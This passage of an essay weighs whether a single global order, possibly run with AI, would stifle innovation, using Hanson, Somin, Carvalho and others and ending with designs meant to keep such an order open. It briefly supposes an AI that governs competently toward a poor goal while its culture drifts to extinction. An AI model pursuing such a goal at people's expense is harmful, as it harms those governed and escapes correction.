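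He accepts that large cultures are good at spreading innovations within themselves, but he worries about rules that everyone must share. One of his examples is payment for organs. Only Iran allows it, so other countries can at least see how it works there. A world authority could forbid it everywhere, and then nobody would learn how it works.

Hanson fears that values will change quickly in harmful directions, whereas value ossification (premise 5) means that they will stop changing. His claim also concerns which values help a culture survive and spread, and these may not be the values most people would call good. He expects that the Amish and the Haredim, two fast-growing religious groups, could eventually replace today's dominant culture, and he regrets this because neither group much values open inquiry. There are about 400,000 Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would number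 410 million in two centuries and pass 8 billion after about 285 years. So cultures could keep competing through birth rates inside a single global order, unless the authority suppressed this competition.

He argues that drift would lead to stagnation through falling birth rates, since fewer people would produce fewer inventions. The link between population and invention weakens as AI takes over research. His figures for 1700 are also rough impressions, and he says he isn't confident about many of the details.

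### When better government makes it worse

Incompetence has probably limited how much of life governments control. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak government may have been a big reason past societies had so much competition. Robin Hanson invented futarchy, in which voters choose how to measure success and betting markets choose the policies. If it works as well as he hopes, governments could run more of society, and perhaps the whole world.

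He admits that this could backfire. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals and keeping its residents comfortable while their culture drifted towards extinction. Any AI that governed well in pursuit of a poor goal would run the same risk.

Hanson offers some reassurance. Places that pursued good goals would improve faster, places that pursued bad ones would get worse faster, and in the long run the better places would win. But that depends on having several places, and a competent world government would make only one choice of goals.

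### Nowhere to go

The legal scholar Ilya Somin puts more weight on individuals who leave. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that "foot voting" is in some ways better than ballot voting. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. Someone who moves to another country is certain to get a different government, so they have a good reason to find out what it is like. A world electorate of billions would make each ballot matter even less, and there would be no other country to move to.

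Somin also thinks governments behave better when they must compete for workers and investment, though the high taxes of the old Dutch Republic suggest that they need not compete by lowering taxes. He concedes that nation states prevent most people from moving freely today, and that a world government could remove those barriers. A poor farmer with no chance of a visa might find it easier to move under a world government than under the present system. But the same government could close its internal borders again, and anyone fleeing the government itself would still have nowhere to go.

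He adds that small risks accumulate. He says that if a democratic world government had a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, the chance over a century would be 37%. The correct figure is 63% (37% is the chance that it would stay democratic), which strengthens his argument.

### Monopoly control of AI

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI could fail to produce the faster growth that many economists expect from it. He calls this a tail risk. In his scenario, governments exempt a few AI companies from ordinary regulation to win a race with foreign rivals. The companies then buy energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that use their models, and eventually merge with the security services.

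The best reason to expect stagnation in Carvalho's scenario is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $10 million rebuilding its factory around an AI system and then save $3 million a year. Once it has rebuilt, the AI supplier can raise its price by $3 million a year and take the whole gain. A manufacturer that expects this won't rebuild. Competition between suppliers would solve the problem, but in this scenario they collude or the state limits their number. Companies with a secure lead would also have less reason to improve their products, and could keep newcomers out.

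He gives other reasons that seem weaker to me. Students might stop learning to program once AI outperforms most programmers, and whole neighbourhoods might lose the habit of work. This would be terrible for those people, but an AI that outperforms them could still do the inventing. Rich families might also have robots make whatever they need, so fewer goods would pass through markets. Measured output would fall, but technology need not be lost, and research might continue for the benefit of a small elite.

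Carvalho's discussion of ownership weakens the hope that a few owners of the AI economy would have an encompassing interest in growth. Someone who owns 51% of a company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls the third but receives only 13% of its profits. By Olson's arithmetic, that person gains from taking a dollar out of the third company as long as this costs the company less than about $7.50. One person can therefore control a large group of companies with a fairly small stake in how well each one does.

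### Reasons to expect continued innovation

Innovation may not depend on a ruler's fear if machines do the research. An authority could tell its AI systems to cure a disease or build a better battery. Carvalho cites a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which income grows without limit within a finite time once AI automates the production of ideas. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who is secure enough may also welcome such progress.

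Machines can supply some rivalry themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games of Go, then improved by playing itself tens of millions of times, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. But in 2023 a human beat a top Go program by exploiting weaknesses that its training had not removed. Copies of one system can share a weakness that none of them exploits, so an order that relied on a single family of AI researchers might need outsiders to find its mistakes. It would also have to let people use what the researchers invented, and interest groups have usually obstructed new technology at that stage.

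AI might weaken those groups too. Max Molden, in an April 2026 essay for Econlib, gives the example of German tax law, which is so complicated that many people need a consultant. If AI can handle the tax code for almost nothing, consultants will lose income and have less money to lobby against simplifying it. Molden expects them to fight back first, perhaps by securing a law that invalidates AI-prepared returns unless a certified human stamps them.

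Molden doesn't discuss another difficulty. When AI fills in tax forms, complexity no longer hurts taxpayers much, so they have less reason to demand a simpler law, and legislators can add favours that nobody notices.

AI could make the favours easier to notice. If a privilege costs each of 100 million households $5 a year but takes $50 worth of somebody's time to discover, nobody looks. If an AI assistant can find it for a cent, everyone can know about it. They may still free ride on any campaign against it, but the information should help in elections, since people are voting anyway. The coalition can also use AI to find allies, draft exemptions and check that its members pay their dues. Groups that couldn't organise before would probably gain most from easier organising, but these include new lobbies as well as consumers. Consumers could lose the benefit if the coalition or its friends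 in government controlled the assistants.

Internal competition could also replace external competition. The Soviet regional councils briefly improved growth in some places, and Japan's domains kept alternatives ready for when the shogunate failed. In his interview with Nothing Human, Hanson suggests letting profit-making firms run more things, even local government, because they have strong reasons to try what others won't. But whoever sets the rules can end the competition, as Khrushchev's successors did with the councils, and internal competition can't test a rule that applies to everyone.

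Finally, slower innovation matters less if people have already found most of the useful technology. A society with cheap energy and no serious disease could stop inventing without losing much, though its rulers might decide too early that it had reached that point. Technological maturity could also make values more likely to become fixed. Hanson thinks that liberal societies spread partly because others saw them succeed and feared being left behind. Once free inquiry no longer produced useful inventions, rulers would have one less reason to tolerate it.

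### What rivalry costs

Even a strong case for stagnation wouldn't settle whether to keep rival states, because rivals can destroy each other. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that global institutions able to settle disputes would reduce the risk of human extinction by making war between great powers less likely, ending arms races in which governments neglect safety, and making it easier for countries to cooperate on pandemics and other shared dangers. The Soviet bioweapons programme shows the danger of arms races. It could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. An AI race also encourages developers to neglect safety, because a developer that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't.

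The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would do enough to prevent extinction. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a world state would have only some 20 times as much reason to prevent it. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from removing the pressure on states to fight and race each other, not from caring about more people. Their reply seems right to me. But a world government could still face rebellions, and Somin points out that nobody could deter it from using nuclear weapons on its own cities.

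Jebari and Adler don't weigh extinction against stagnation or tyranny. A simple comparison shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a single order cuts extinction risk to a tenth of what it would be among rivals, but has a 50% chance of becoming permanently stagnant. Count an open world that survives ten centuries as worth 1, a stagnant one as 0.2 and extinction as 0, and assume that rival states would stay open:

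| Extinction risk per century among rivals | Expected value with rivals | Expected value of a single order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk for this century at 1 in 6, a figure that also covers irreversible collapse. If that risk lasted, the single order would be much better despite the stagnation. If the risk were 1%, the single order would be much worse. The comparison also depends on the value of the stagnant world. If that world were comfortable and worth 0.8, the single order would be clearly better in the first two rows and about equal in the third. If it were cruel, its value could be negative.

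It may also be possible to reduce global risks without ending competition between states. Jebari and Adler use "world system of governance" to mean anything from a close union of sovereign states to a world state, and they expect these to reduce extinction risk in similar ways. They describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to put the most destructive weapons under controls that need the agreement of several separate authorities. States would give up the power to destroy one another but otherwise stay independent, and could go on competing in laws, science and ways of life. Somin adds that a few large powers can often solve a global problem by agreement, because each knows that the deal will collapse if it doesn't take part. One of his examples is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer.

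If agreements like these can control AI and weapons, most of the safety benefit is possible without a single global order. But the agreements might not hold if one country thought it could win outright.

### Designs that could keep an order open

If a single order did form, its founders could try to build in substitutes for outside rivals. Each design needs somebody with the power to enforce it against the central authority:

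| Design | Premise it addresses | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Federalism with free movement | 4, by providing a substitute for outside rivals | Member states with their own taxes, courts and police |
| Expiry dates for laws and mandates | 1, by making coalitions win their privileges again | Courts and officials who refuse to apply expired laws |
| Protected dissent | 5, by keeping alternative values alive | Member states that can shelter people and host their computers |
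| Prediction markets | 2, by exposing policies that slow progress | Independent statisticians, and whoever pays out the bets |
| Time-limited AI institutions | 4, by letting independent powers return | Members that keep their own AI and must agree to any renewal |

**Federalism** has the best record, but it tends to weaken over time. Somin notes that central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises. Member states can also agree to stop competing. About 140 governments have endorsed a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms. Whatever the merits of that tax, a world legislature could make such agreements binding everywhere. A more serious problem is that a member state strong enough to resist the centre could also fight a civil war. Deudney's idea of shared control over the worst weapons might reduce this danger by leaving members enough force to resist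 arrest or annexation but not enough to destroy one another.

**Expiry dates** end a privilege unless legislators renew it, whereas a privilege normally lasts until somebody repeals it. With an 80% chance of renewal each time, a privilege would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten renewals. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. In practice, legislators often renew laws with little debate, as the US Congress did several times with surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. Expiry also endangers good laws, since a bill of rights with the same chance of renewal would be just as likely to disappear. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did with its councils. A lobby couldn't spend years cultivating these legislators before they took office, because nobody would know who they would be, but it could still offer them jobs after they leave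 office.

**Protected dissent** needs more than a right to free speech, because the world authority would interpret that right. The Dutch Republic helped Galileo because the Pope had no power over its printers. A modern equivalent would be a province that could refuse to extradite a writer and run its own AI models on its own machines. Having its own models would matter more if most people got their information through AI assistants. The province would have to tolerate writing that the rest of the world considered dangerous, and some of it, such as instructions for making a virus, would be dangerous.

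**Prediction markets** would guide policy under futarchy, using a measure of welfare chosen by voters. For example, traders would bet on the measure's value in ten years if the government grants existing steel firms an exclusive licence, and separately on its value if it doesn't. If the prices are 101 with the licence and 103 without, the government refuses the licence and cancels the first set of bets. A lobby would have to lose money to keep the price wrong. According to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), several cryptocurrency organisations and an Indian health agency have been testing the idea.

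The lobby would do better to change the measure, or the statistics behind it. *Futarchy Futurism* says people would still argue in public about values, so the markets wouldn't prevent ossification. Traders in a single global order would also have no evidence from other countries that had tried the policy the government rejected. Hanson's own warning applies too, since markets that made the central authority more competent could also help it suppress every alternative.

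**Time-limited AI institutions** would let states pool control of dangerous AI for, say, 20 years without creating a permanent ruler. But past temporary treaties suggest that governments seldom take back powers that seem to be working. The European Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year treaty expired in 2002, but its work passed to the European Community and not back to its members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Both decisions may have been wise.

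Members of an AI institution would have a real choice at the end of its term only if they could manage without it. They would need their own engineers, computers and reasonably capable AI. Carvalho recommends something close to this for democracies outside the United States, which he says should develop "sovereign AI". The institution's computers could also require fresh authorisation from several members, so that its powers would lapse if members did nothing. But members with capable AI of their own could start racing again as soon as they left, or secretly before then, so making it easier to leave would weaken the institution's protection against the race it was meant to stop.
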